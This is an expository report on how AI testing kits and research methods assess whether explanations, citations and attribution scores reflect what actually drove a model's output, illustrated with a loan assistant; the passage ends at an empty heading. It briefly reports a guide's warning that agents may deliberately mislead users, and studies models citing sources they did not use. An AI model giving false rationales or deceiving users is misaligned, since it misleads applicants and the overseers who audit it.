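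These tests address real dangers, since a false statement about a candidate's skills could lead her to apply for the wrong job. But an explanation could pass the hallucination tests and still give the wrong reason for the match. Suppose the feature tells a hotel receptionist that she is a strong match because she has four years of front-desk experience and speaks Japanese, but it actually rated her highly because of her last employer's famous name. Her experience and her Japanese are both in her profile, so the explanation scores two out of two for factual accuracy. It may also get a perfect score for consistency, because every reworded profile still names that employer.

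AIDX counted incompleteness as a form of hallucination, but only in the sense of omitting critical details found in the profile or job description. An explanation can include every important qualification in the profile and still leave out the factor that decided the match.

The bias test is the most likely to detect any effect of the hotel's name, because workplace prestige was one of its categories. If changing the employer changed the assessment, a tester could then read the two explanations to see whether either mentioned the employer. The tester could also check the reasons the feature did give by deleting Japanese from the profile and seeing whether the assessment was still "strong match".

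This would probably have added little work. AIDX spent 40 working days on the project, 15 of them on developing and dividing up the test datasets, and SEEK spent another four. The pairs of profiles already existed, so the extra work would mostly have been rereading answers AIDX had already collected.

A tester would also need to know whether the same model scores the match and writes the explanation. If a conventional model produces the score and a language model then writes the text, the tester would have to compare the text with what moved the conventional model's score, which is easier to establish than what moved a language model's.

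### Japan's guide: is a rationale displayed?

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, first published its guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024. The guide lists explainability among ten perspectives for evaluating systems built on language models. The current version, 1.20, published in Japanese on July 7, 2026, adds two perspectives for AI agents, covering their autonomous behavior and their interaction with the outside world.

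Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025, English version) sets the goal for explainability as people being able to confirm the basis for an output "to a technically reasonable extent". It gives two general sample items, which the institute kept in the guide's newer version. The first is for systems that can show the rationale behind an output, such as its sources or the system's internal operation. The tester enters various test data and checks whether the rationale appears. The second covers whether systems that reason in steps can show the user the reasoning that led to the output.

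The first item is a technical test because the tester has to run the system, but it measures only the share of answers that come with a rationale. The loan assistant could score 1,000 out of 1,000, and its answer about the applicant who volunteers at a mosque would count as a success. The item also covers only systems built to show a rationale, so a vendor could avoid it by leaving that function out.

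The guide's stated benefits partly explain this. According to the guide, a visible rationale lets users check how credible an output is, makes the output more convincing, and reduces misunderstanding and distrust. Making an output more convincing only makes it more plausible. Reducing distrust helps only when the output deserves trust, and an applicant is right to distrust the sentence about her debt ratio.

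The 2026 version adds two sample items for agents. One is whether the system can detect that its goal has changed, that information has gone missing or that a hallucination has occurred during a long chain of reasoning, and can then stop, restart or hand over to a human. This is closer to monitoring than to explanation, but a tester could make it demanding, for instance by inserting a false income figure halfway through a task and checking whether the system catches it.

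The other item is a valuable check of access, testing whether the operator can obtain the agent's chain of thought. Elsewhere the guide mentions an argument that operators should not collect or store these traces, for safety reasons. It suggests that operators who do store them could encrypt them, then decrypt them to find the cause when something goes wrong. An auditor would also need an agreed way to have them decrypted for testing.

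The new version also warns that an agent may deliberately mislead its users with false answers. The warning appears under explainability, but none of the four sample items there checks whether a displayed rationale is true.

### What the Japanese tool's explainability score can mean

In September 2025 the institute released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, an open-source tool based on the guide. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026), a report by a task force of companies that tried the tool, describes how it works. It came with 258 automated questions and 92 checklist questions. For an automated question, the tool sends a prompt to the system, and a second AI model judges whether the answer follows a stated policy for what a good answer should do. Human evaluators fill in the checklist, which covers matters that automated questions cannot confirm,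 such as how the organization runs the system. The tool uses the results to score each of the ten perspectives and can display the scores on a radar chart.

Explainability therefore gets a score beside those for fairness and robustness, which makes the three look equally well tested. But neither the model-judged questions nor the checklist questions can show that an explanation is faithful. The judging model sees only the prompt, the answer and the policy, so it can tell whether the loan assistant gave the expected kind of reason, but not what caused the recommendation. A checklist answer records only what the evaluator knows or believes about the system. An assessor who receives an explainability score from this tool should ask which questions produced it and how much each one counted.

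The institute sets no pass mark, because how safe a system needs to be depends on its use. It intends the scores mainly for comparing one system before and after a change. Such comparisons are risky for explainability, because if the bank instructs the assistant to give longer reasons, the assistant's score might well rise without the reasons becoming more accurate.

Users can add their own questions, so the bank could load 200 pairs of applications, with and without a particular detail. But the tool checks each answer against a policy, so the bank would have to compare the answers within each pair itself.

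Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists white-box evaluation as a possibility to explore, but notes significant technical and cost-related obstacles. It also lists "interpretability" among the tool's development needs, meaning that the tool should show the reasoning behind judgments made in its qualitative evaluations. This would not help anyone understand the system under test. The guide acknowledges that tools can hardly automate every perspective and recommends combining them with other methods.

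### Explabox: why text classifiers are easier

Explabox, an open-source toolkit developed for the Netherlands police, runs explanation methods alongside tests of fairness, robustness and security. It has four steps. "Explore" describes the data, "examine" measures the model's performance, "explain" produces local and global explanations, and "expose" changes the inputs to look for weaknesses.

Explabox can combine tests of explainability, fairness and robustness because it was built for text classifiers, models that assign each text a label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might sort reports from the public into "fraud" and "other". To explain one result, software can remove different words from the report a thousand times, record how the probability of "fraud" changes, and calculate a score for each word. To test fairness, it can swap the names in the report, and to test robustness,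 it can add typing errors. All three tests send altered text to the same model and compare labels or probabilities. Nobody has to judge whether two paragraphs of free text mean the same thing, and most classifiers give the same output every time for the same text.

Another difference is that the software calculates an explanation from the classifier's behavior, but the loan assistant writes its own. A calculated explanation can be wrong, though it is based on evidence about what changes the output, while a model can write a reason without any such evidence.

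Running an explanation method doesn't test whether the explanation is accurate. This limits both Explabox and AI Verify's check 2.1.1, which outputs a set of contribution values. If the software reports that "invoice" contributed most to the label "fraud", a tester still needs to establish that the classifier depends on that word to the degree reported.

The bank could use this approach by treating its assistant as a classifier with two labels, "approve" and "refer", and ignoring everything else it writes. Removing passages one at a time, with enough repeated runs, would probably reveal the effect of the line about the mosque. But the applicant receives the sentence about her debt ratio, and someone would have to compare that sentence with the test results.

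### UK guidance and general test suites

The UK's cross-government AI testing framework is written guidance for public bodies, not a tool that runs tests. A department that follows it has to choose its own explainability tests, and two departments could reasonably choose very different ones. An assessor who reads that a system was tested under the framework should therefore ask to see the tests.

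The large research suites for language models mostly leave out explainability. Stanford University's HELM measures accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. TrustLLM, an academic benchmark, scores truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It also discusses transparency and accountability as principles of trustworthy AI but does not score them. COMPL-AI, a suite based on the EU's AI Act, does report on interpretability, but it uses measures of confidence to assess it.

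Inspect is different because it has no fixed list of qualities to measure. A tester could write an explainability test in it, using a solver to send both versions of each loan application and a scorer to compare the recommendations and stated reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute is unlikely to make this a priority. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the UK institute announced in February 2025 that it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as criminal misuse and risks to national security, and would not deal with bias.

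In the table, "run" means a kit applies an explanation method and returns values, whether or not anyone checks that the explanation is right.

| Kit | Type of system | Status of explainability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify toolkit (2023) | Conventional classification and regression models | Run, with no pass mark |
| AI Verify framework (2025), traditional AI | Conventional models | Run (feature contributions), plus a documentation check |
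| AI Verify framework (2025), generative AI | Language models and other generative systems | Documented, through one check on the choice of model |
| Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit | Applications built on language models | Absent from the Starter Kit's five risks |
| Japan's guide, version 1.20 | Language model systems and agents | Sample items on whether a rationale or reasoning trace is available, and on catching errors in an agent's reasoning |
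| Japan's evaluation tool | Systems that take in and produce text | Scored, but not by comparing explanations with causes |
| Explabox | Text classifiers | Run |
| UK cross-government framework | AI systems in public bodies | Left to the team that follows the guidance |
| HELM | Language models | Absent |
| TrustLLM | Language models | Absent from the six scored qualities |
| Inspect | Language models and agents | Depends on the tests the user writes |

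## Confidence and citation scores used in place of explanations

Test kits sometimes use two kinds of easily automated score in place of an explainability result. One measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the other measures whether its citations support what it wrote. Both are useful to a bank, but neither shows why the model made a recommendation.

### COMPL-AI: interpretability measured as confidence

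In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) searched the EU's AI Act for requirements they could turn into benchmarks for language models. They treated explainability and interpretability as separate requirements. They found no adequate tools for explainability, and in particular no rigorous way to measure how explainable an output is. They also considered the explanations models give on request too unreliable to use. Their benchmark suite therefore has no explainability score.

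For interpretability, which they took from Articles 13 and 14, they measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One test gives the model trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, then uses a second prompt to have it judge whether its answer was correct. The other uses one small task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which the model picks the film that a row of emojis describes. In this test, confidence is measured from the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers.

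Both tests use the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 20 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 90%, so its gap is 0. The second has an accuracy of 50%, so its gap is 0.10. The error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

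COMPL-AI reports all its results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Here it presumably subtracts the error from 1, so an error of 0.04 would become a score of 0.96. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 for interpretability and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.93. Eight of the nine open models scored between 0.80 and 0.88, and the ninth, Qwen1.5-72B, scored 0.61. Claude 3 Opus has no score. A model's scores on the two tests can differ widely. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.93 on trivia and 0.69 on emojis.

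The formula uses only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. If the 100 answers above were loan recommendations, replacing every written reason with a different one would leave the error at 0.04. An assistant that marks down applicants who mention a mosque can be perfectly calibrated, as long as it is right as often as its confidence implies. Even a model that guesses at yes-or-no questions has an error of zero if it claims 50% confidence each time and is right half the time.

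The average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the assistant makes 20 recommendations at 80% confidence, ten of them for applicants from a religious minority. It gets six of those ten right and all ten of the others. Overall it is right in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points for the minority applicants and underconfident by 20 for the rest. Calculating the error separately for each group would reveal this and would be a good fairness test, but it wouldn't show what led to the mistakes.

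Guldimann and colleagues defend their use of calibration by arguing that most methods for studying a model's internal workings do not scale to realistic uses, while calibration at least lets people judge how far to trust a model's assessment of its own answers. They concede that it covers only part of a broad requirement. Their argument is partly convincing as a reading of Article 14, because a loan officer who knows that the model is right half the time when it reports 60% confidence can interpret its output better than one who doesn't. The label is harder to defend, because a compliance officer who reads "interpretability: 0.98" is unlikely to guess that half of the score comes from naming films.

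The suite's averages make the missing explainability test hard to notice. GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score of 0.71 is the mean of four results: 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for interpretability, 0.97 for admitting that it is an AI, and 0 for watermarking its text. The lack of a watermark lowered every model's transparency score, but no model lost points for explainability because the suite didn't test it.

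The maintainers have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect and warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. In March 2026, the project's code repository, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), still listed the two calibration tests under interpretability and listed no test for explainability.

A bank that wants to use calibration should measure it on its own applications, since a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be well calibrated on lending. The bank must also decide what counts as a right answer. Repayment records can't provide one for refused applicants, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. The bank could instead have a panel of experienced officers decide a sample of cases without seeing the assistant's recommendations.

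### Does the source support the answer?

Many assistants answer from documents that software fetches for them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. When an application arrives, a search component searches the bank's lending policy for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the application. IMDA's Starter Kit compares this to an open-book exam. A student can fail by finding the wrong chapter, or by finding the right one and not basing the answer on it.

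IMDA tests the two steps separately. For retrieval, the tester lists the passages that the search should find for each application. Precision is the share of fetched passages that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the search fetched. If four sections of the policy apply and the search returns five sections, three of them correct, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. IMDA suggests starting with recall, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages. Without a list, a second language model can judge whether each fetched passage is relevant, but this measures only precision, since nobody knows what the search missed.

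For the second step, the tester measures groundedness, the share of statements in the answer that the fetched text supports. IMDA notes that this is also called a "faithfulness score", and DeepEval, one of the tools it lists, uses that name. "Faithfulness" here means faithfulness to the fetched text.

Citations allow a finer check, because each one links a sentence to a particular passage. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the two usual measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to full support for their sentence. A citation fails if its sentence lacks full support, or if its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations are enough without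 it.

Suppose the loan assistant writes in one sentence that the applicant's debt payments are 41% of her income, citing the application form for the income, a bank statement for the payments, and the covering letter. The form and the statement together support the figure, and the letter adds nothing. In a second sentence, the assistant writes, without a citation, that the bank refers applicants above 40%. Citation recall is one sentence out of two, and citation precision is two citations out of three.

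Gao and colleagues automated the check of whether a cited source supports a statement, using a natural language inference model, which decides whether one text follows from another. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports that some later methods use general language models as judges or split sentences into single claims before checking them.

One of Gao and colleagues' own comparisons shows the limits of these measures. They had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, about 27% of the sentences passed the recall test, even though the passages were added afterwards and could not have influenced the answers.

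### Did the model use the source?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish two properties a good citation should have, correctness and faithfulness. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this from memory and then cite any document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and it can't be detected by comparing the statement with the document.

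To look for it, they had Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, answer real search questions using five passages. They then copied a few words from a statement in each answer into a passage the model had not cited for that statement, and asked again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was a randomly chosen document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

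Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted no words. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. After planting, 79% to 90% of answers cited the altered passage somewhere, but all of them had cited it before, so these figures don't show that planting caused the citations. For relevant but uncited passages, planting moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After four words of that answer were added to the end of a plot summary for a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

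They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, although the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a source. They don't establish where the answer came from, since the model may have relied on the Ledger article both times. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason for the behavior by altering the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. Strengthening the parts of the model involved restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.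 They studied one model, mainly on questions about single facts.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests more directly whether a model's answer comes from the passages it fetched. It replaces a number, usually a date, with a false one in every passage and asks the question again. An answer with the false number shows that the model used the passages, while an answer with the original number shows that it relied on its training. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from training. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from training still carried a citation.

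The rate depends on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when the date was moved by more than a century, so a single figure is not a fixed property of a model. The method covers only claims that contain a number, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are likely to have.

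Standard support checkers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That explains why even a perfect checker would fail in ordinary use, but in the experiment the altered passages contradicted the claims that came from training, and the checkers still missed the contradiction. Evidently they were also bad at noticing a changed number. A bank should test its own checker on a few dozen altered figures before relying on its scores.

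Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the model's own citations and work out which sentences influenced a statement. Their software removes random sets of sentences from the documents and records how likely the model is to write the same statement each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was kept and 0 if the software removed it. The weight w₁ is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero and needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

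ContextCite can trace errors that a support check cannot. If the loan assistant misreads a rent payment as income, a support check finds only that no passage supports the income figure, while ContextCite should point to the line about rent. The method requires access to token probabilities. It also has trouble when the model learned a fact in training or when several passages contain it, because removing one sentence then changes little. When Abbas and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-7B to separate claims based on the passages from claims based on training, it scored 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So although a high weight is good evidence that a sentence influenced the claim, a low weight does not show where the claim came from.

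The bank can run the substitution test using only its own documents and the assistant's outputs. It could raise the debt limit from 40% to 45% in a test copy of the lending policy, then run the application with the 41% ratio 20 times under each version. If the assistant cites the altered policy but still gives the limit as 40%, it did not take the figure from that policy. The tester has to change every mention of the limit, including in headings. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original values in the passage titles, which roughly doubled their measured rates.

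### When these scores are enough

Calibrated confidence scores are enough for deciding which recommendations a loan officer should examine most closely. Groundedness and citation scores are enough when a reader needs to verify a statement and the source is authoritative. For example, an employee who asks the bank's chatbot how many days of leave she has can follow the citation to the staff handbook. If the handbook gives the same number, she can rely on it regardless of how the model produced its answer.

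A refused applicant, by contrast, is asking what decided her case. Even if every figure in the assistant's answer had a correct citation and the model had used every cited passage, the line about the mosque could still have changed "approve" to "refer". Citation scores would miss this because they cover only the sources the model cited. To explain a refusal or investigate discrimination, the assessor needs tests that change the application and compare the results.

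An assessment report should name each score after what the tester measured and state the data and standard used. The vendor's claims and the results in this table are invented.

| Vendor's claim | Entry in the assessment report |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: 0.96 | Calibration error of 0.04 on 100 past applications, compared with the decisions of a panel of loan officers |
| Faithfulness: 95% | Groundedness: the fetched documents supported 95% of statements, as judged by a language model |
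| Citation accuracy: 90% | Citation precision 90%, citation recall 82%; no test of whether the model used the cited passages |
| Answers based on bank policy | After a change to the debt limit in the policy, 18 of 20 answers applied the new limit |

Explainability should have its own line in the report, outside any average, even if the only entry is "not tested".

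## Testing claims about which parts of the input mattered

An assessor who asks for attribution scores might receive a chart for one loan application, with a long bar beside "missed payment" and a short one beside "postcode". The assessor then has to find out whether the bars are right. Producing and checking such a chart takes four steps: choosing which parts of the input to score, choosing which output to explain, computing the scores and testing them. AI Verify's feature-contribution check computes the scores but does not test them.

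A tester can divide the input into tokens, words, sentences, paragraphs or the fields of a form. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) do not count tokens as interpretable units in *ICX360*. For the loan assistant, fields suit the application form and sentences suit the covering letter. If the tester treats the whole letter as one part, its score can't show the effect of the line about the mosque separately from the rest.

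The simplest output to explain is the probability that the assistant recommends "refer". The tester also has to choose how to remove a field, which could mean deleting it, writing "not provided" or filling in a typical applicant's value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices like this one. A missed payment will probably get a higher score when the tester compares it with a perfect record than with a blank.

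### Shapley values for three fields

Suppose an application has three fields: income (I), a missed payment (M) and postcode (P). The tester runs the assistant with every combination of fields, marking the others "not provided", and finds these probabilities of "refer":

| Fields included | None | I | M | P | I, M | I, P | M, P | I, M, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "refer" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

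The three fields together raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.90. The Shapley value divides this increase of 0.70 among them:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of fields, S is a set of fields that leaves out field i, and v(S) is the probability of "refer" when the application contains only the fields in S. The second bracket is how much adding field i to S changes that probability. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the fields in S would come before field i if the tester added the fields one at a time in random order. The sum covers every possible S.

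The missed payment adds 0.40 to an empty application, 0.40 to income, 0.50 to postcode, and 0.50 to income and postcode together. With three fields the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its score is

(1/3 × 0.40) + (1/6 × 0.40) + (1/6 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 0.50) = 0.45.

The same calculation gives 0.10 for income and 0.15 for postcode. The three scores add up to 0.70, as Shapley values always do when each combination has one fixed result. The method is also popular because it gives equal scores to fields that contribute equally to every combination, and zero to a field that never changes the result.

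The scores still leave out how inputs interact. Postcode's score of 0.15 is an average: postcode adds 0.10 when the application shows no missed payment and 0.20 when it shows one. An assessor who suspects that postcode is standing in for ethnicity should look at both figures, because the assistant penalizes a missed payment more heavily in some neighborhoods than in others. The scores also don't tell applicants what to change. Income's 0.10 is the effect of giving the assistant this applicant's income instead of withholding it, and the effect of earning more could be quite different.

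### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common tests check whether the fields with the highest scores matter most. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output's probability when the tester removes the top fields. Removing the missed payment lowers the probability of "refer" from 0.90 to 0.40, so its comprehensiveness is 0.50. Sufficiency is the fall in the same probability when the tester keeps only the top fields. With only the missed payment, the probability is 0.60, so its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A good choice of fields has high comprehensiveness and, under this definition, low sufficiency. Adding postcode to the missed payment raises comprehensiveness to 0.60 and lowers sufficiency to 0.10.

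A vendor's figures mean little without the formula used to calculate them. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) also divides by the number of fields, which would turn the comprehensiveness of 0.50 into 0.17. It describes a high sufficiency score as good, although its formula gives a high value when the top fields fail to reproduce the output. Other researchers rescale sufficiency so that a higher score is better.

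Testing scores by removing fields is somewhat circular when the method computed them by removing fields. A stricter test uses a change that the method didn't use, such as editing "missed payment" to "all payments on time". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of test in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. In the example, the Shapley scores predict that removing the missed payment will lower the probability by 0.45, and it falls by 0.50, so the scores pass at a tolerance of 0.10 but fail at 0.03.

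### Gradients and attention

Someone with the model's weights can compute scores without rerunning the model on many altered applications. Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. The simplest, saliency, scores each token by the size of that effect. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the token's numbers. Integrated gradients average the gradient at several points between a blank input and the real one.

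Gradient methods are fast, but they measure sensitivity to changes far smaller than replacing a word. A token can have a small gradient even though deleting it changes the recommendation.

Attention-based methods use weights that the model already computes to control how much information it takes from each earlier token. A large weight doesn't show that the information affected the answer, and researchers have disputed using attention as an explanation since at least 2019.

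### The number of runs

*Shapley in Context* (2026) recommends Shapley values to financial firms for managing model risk, but names the amount of computation they require as a notable limitation. Testing every combination of fields is practical for three fields but not for 21, so testers usually sample. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used sampling to explain how four small open models predicted loan repayment from 21 fields. They added the fields in four random orders and filled in absent fields from five typical applicants. They estimate that this takes about 440 calls per application (4 × 22 × 5), compared with about 2,205 for KernelSHAP, an older sampling method. Even at the lower figure, the 250 applications they explained required about 110,000 calls.

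They had the model write its probability as a number, so each combination needed only one call. The scores then show what influenced that number, which may not match how often the model would recommend "refer". A tester who counts recommendations instead needs many runs of each combination. With 100 runs for each of the eight combinations above, 800 in all, the 95% margin of error on postcode's score would be about 0.06, which is still too large to tell whether postcode mattered more than income.

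Random variation also breaks the rule that the scores add up to the total. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the formula uses each combination's result several times, and that a fresh run may give a different result each time. Storing the first result and reusing it makes the scores add up again, but a fluke in that result then affects every score that depends on it.

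They also describe two shortcuts. Leave-one-out removes one field at a time, which takes 22 calls for 21 fields. In the three-field example, it gives income 0.10, the missed payment 0.50 and postcode 0.20. These scores add up to 0.80, although the total increase is only 0.70. A sliding window tries all the combinations within a small group of neighboring fields while keeping everything outside the group, then moves along by one field. With groups of three, 21 fields need at most 152 combinations. However, the scores may not add up to the total increase, and two equally important fields can receive different scores because of their positions on the form.

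With any of these methods, the tester can add a field that should not matter, such as a random reference number. That field's score shows roughly how large a score can arise by chance.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of calls to the original model in a different way. They collect its prompts and answers and train a second model to recognize which prompt sentences and answer sentences belong together. They then use the second model to train a third, which scores new prompts without calling the original. Users have to repeat the training for each model they want to explain. The method also learns from observed associations, as its designers acknowledge, so it might link the sentence about the 41% debt ratio to the debt figures in the file whether or not those figures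 decided the case.

### Turning a long answer into a number

The Shapley formula needs one number for each combination of input parts, so the tester must turn each text output into a number. The tester can do this by having software compute the probability that the model would write the original answer, word for word, from the altered application. This method requires access to token probabilities, and it counts a harmless rewording as a change.

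When only the text is available, software can measure how similar the new answer is to the original. *TokenSHAP* (2024) does this by converting both answers into lists of numbers and comparing them. But answers with different decisions can look very similar, such as "Refer. Debt payments take up 41% of income" and "Approve. Debt payments take up 41% of income". In a user study in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), people perceived scores based on text similarity as more faithful than scores based on probability, but the automated tests showed no such advantage.

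Similarity scores also pick up chance differences between answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by collecting many answers to the original prompt and many to a version with one token changed. They then test whether the two groups differ by more than the answers to the original prompt differ among themselves. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but a 300-token letter, with five replacements for each token and 20 answers to each version, would take 30,000 calls. The replacements are words with similar meanings, so the method could also miss the effect of mentioning the mosque if every replacement were just another word for a mosque.

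For the loan assistant, scoring the recommendation alone and checking the written reason separately takes less work. Separating them is harder when the assistant writes its reason first, because a field may affect the recommendation through that text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through each generated step back to the prompt. On two sets of questions, this improved the faithfulness scores of five existing methods by 11% on average.

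### When the altered text looks unnatural

Deleting words from an input can change a model's output simply because the remaining text is odd. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often such changes make sentences from movie reviews unnatural, counting an altered sentence as unnatural if a model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.

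For a small Gemma model trained to follow instructions, deleting the highest-scoring tokens made between 20% and 81% of sentences unnatural, depending on which method chose the tokens. Replacing those tokens with placeholder symbols made at least 93% unnatural. For a copy of the model fine-tuned on the reviews, no kind of replacement made more than 2.3% of sentences unnatural. A removal test that works on a specialized classifier may therefore fail on a chatbot.

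One proposed test uses another language model to replace tokens with fluent text, which reduced the share of unnatural sentences to between 1% and 11% for the instruction-following model. The test ranks attribution methods by how many tokens this editor has to replace before the prediction flips. On the fine-tuned model, the editor had to replace 32% to 35% of the tokens in a review sentence when guided by the best gradient method, compared with 44% to 46% when tokens were chosen at random. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did about as badly as random choice, though integrated gradients may have suffered because the test averaged over only five points. On a news-sorting task, no method was much better than random.

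Training an editor takes time, and using one weakens the test a little. The editor is given the target prediction, so the prediction may flip because of what the editor wrote rather than what it replaced.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on inputs with parts missing, so that such inputs are no longer unusual when they appear in a test. A bank that rents its model usually can't do this, and a retrained model might rely on different parts of the application anyway. It is easier for the bank to replace a field with "not provided", which is an ordinary entry because real applicants leave fields blank. The bank should also try a neutral value, in case the assistant treats a blank as a bad sign.

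### Why methods rank the same fields differently

In the three-field example, postcode scores 0.10 if the tester adds it to an empty application, 0.15 by the Shapley formula and 0.20 if the tester removes it from the full application. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order. They also cite a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

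They recommend publishing the choices behind the scores. For the example above, the entry could read "three fields; probability of 'refer'; absent fields marked 'not provided'; all eight combinations; 100 runs each". This takes almost no effort and lets another tester repeat the work, but it doesn't show which method to trust.

Test scores can be misleading when used to compare attribution methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which erase tokens at random with probabilities based on their attribution scores. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text and so does better on sufficiency. On movie reviews, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average and beat six established methods, which kept between 8 and 21.

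Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of the text. They compared eight methods with random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two sets of writing tasks. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, three of the eight did worse than random scores on one model. On the other model, the best method scored 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept at least half the words.

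The paper's own gradient method had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on the model where it led by more, the lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, the two best averages on that model are for attention and Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's internal representation. Both scored below random when the dataset was included. A bank therefore has little reason to adopt a method on its reputation. It can compare two or three methods on its own applications, with random scores as a control, though this multiplies the number of runs.

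One model's scores also cannot be used in place of another's. AlMarri and colleagues compared the language models' scores on the loan data with those of LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees. The two sets of scores agreed only 60% of the time on whether a field raised or lowered the prediction. The language models' scores also often contradicted the models' own descriptions of each field's effect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found more overlap between models. Interest rate and loan amount were important in every model, but some fields had opposite effects in different models.

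Even retraining the same model can change how the inputs rank in importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are correlated, as income and postcode often are. In a preliminary test on a language model fine-tuned five times with different random seeds, attention ranked 14.5% of neighboring token pairs inconsistently. The bank should therefore recompute its scores whenever the vendor updates the model.

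### Rewording and repetition

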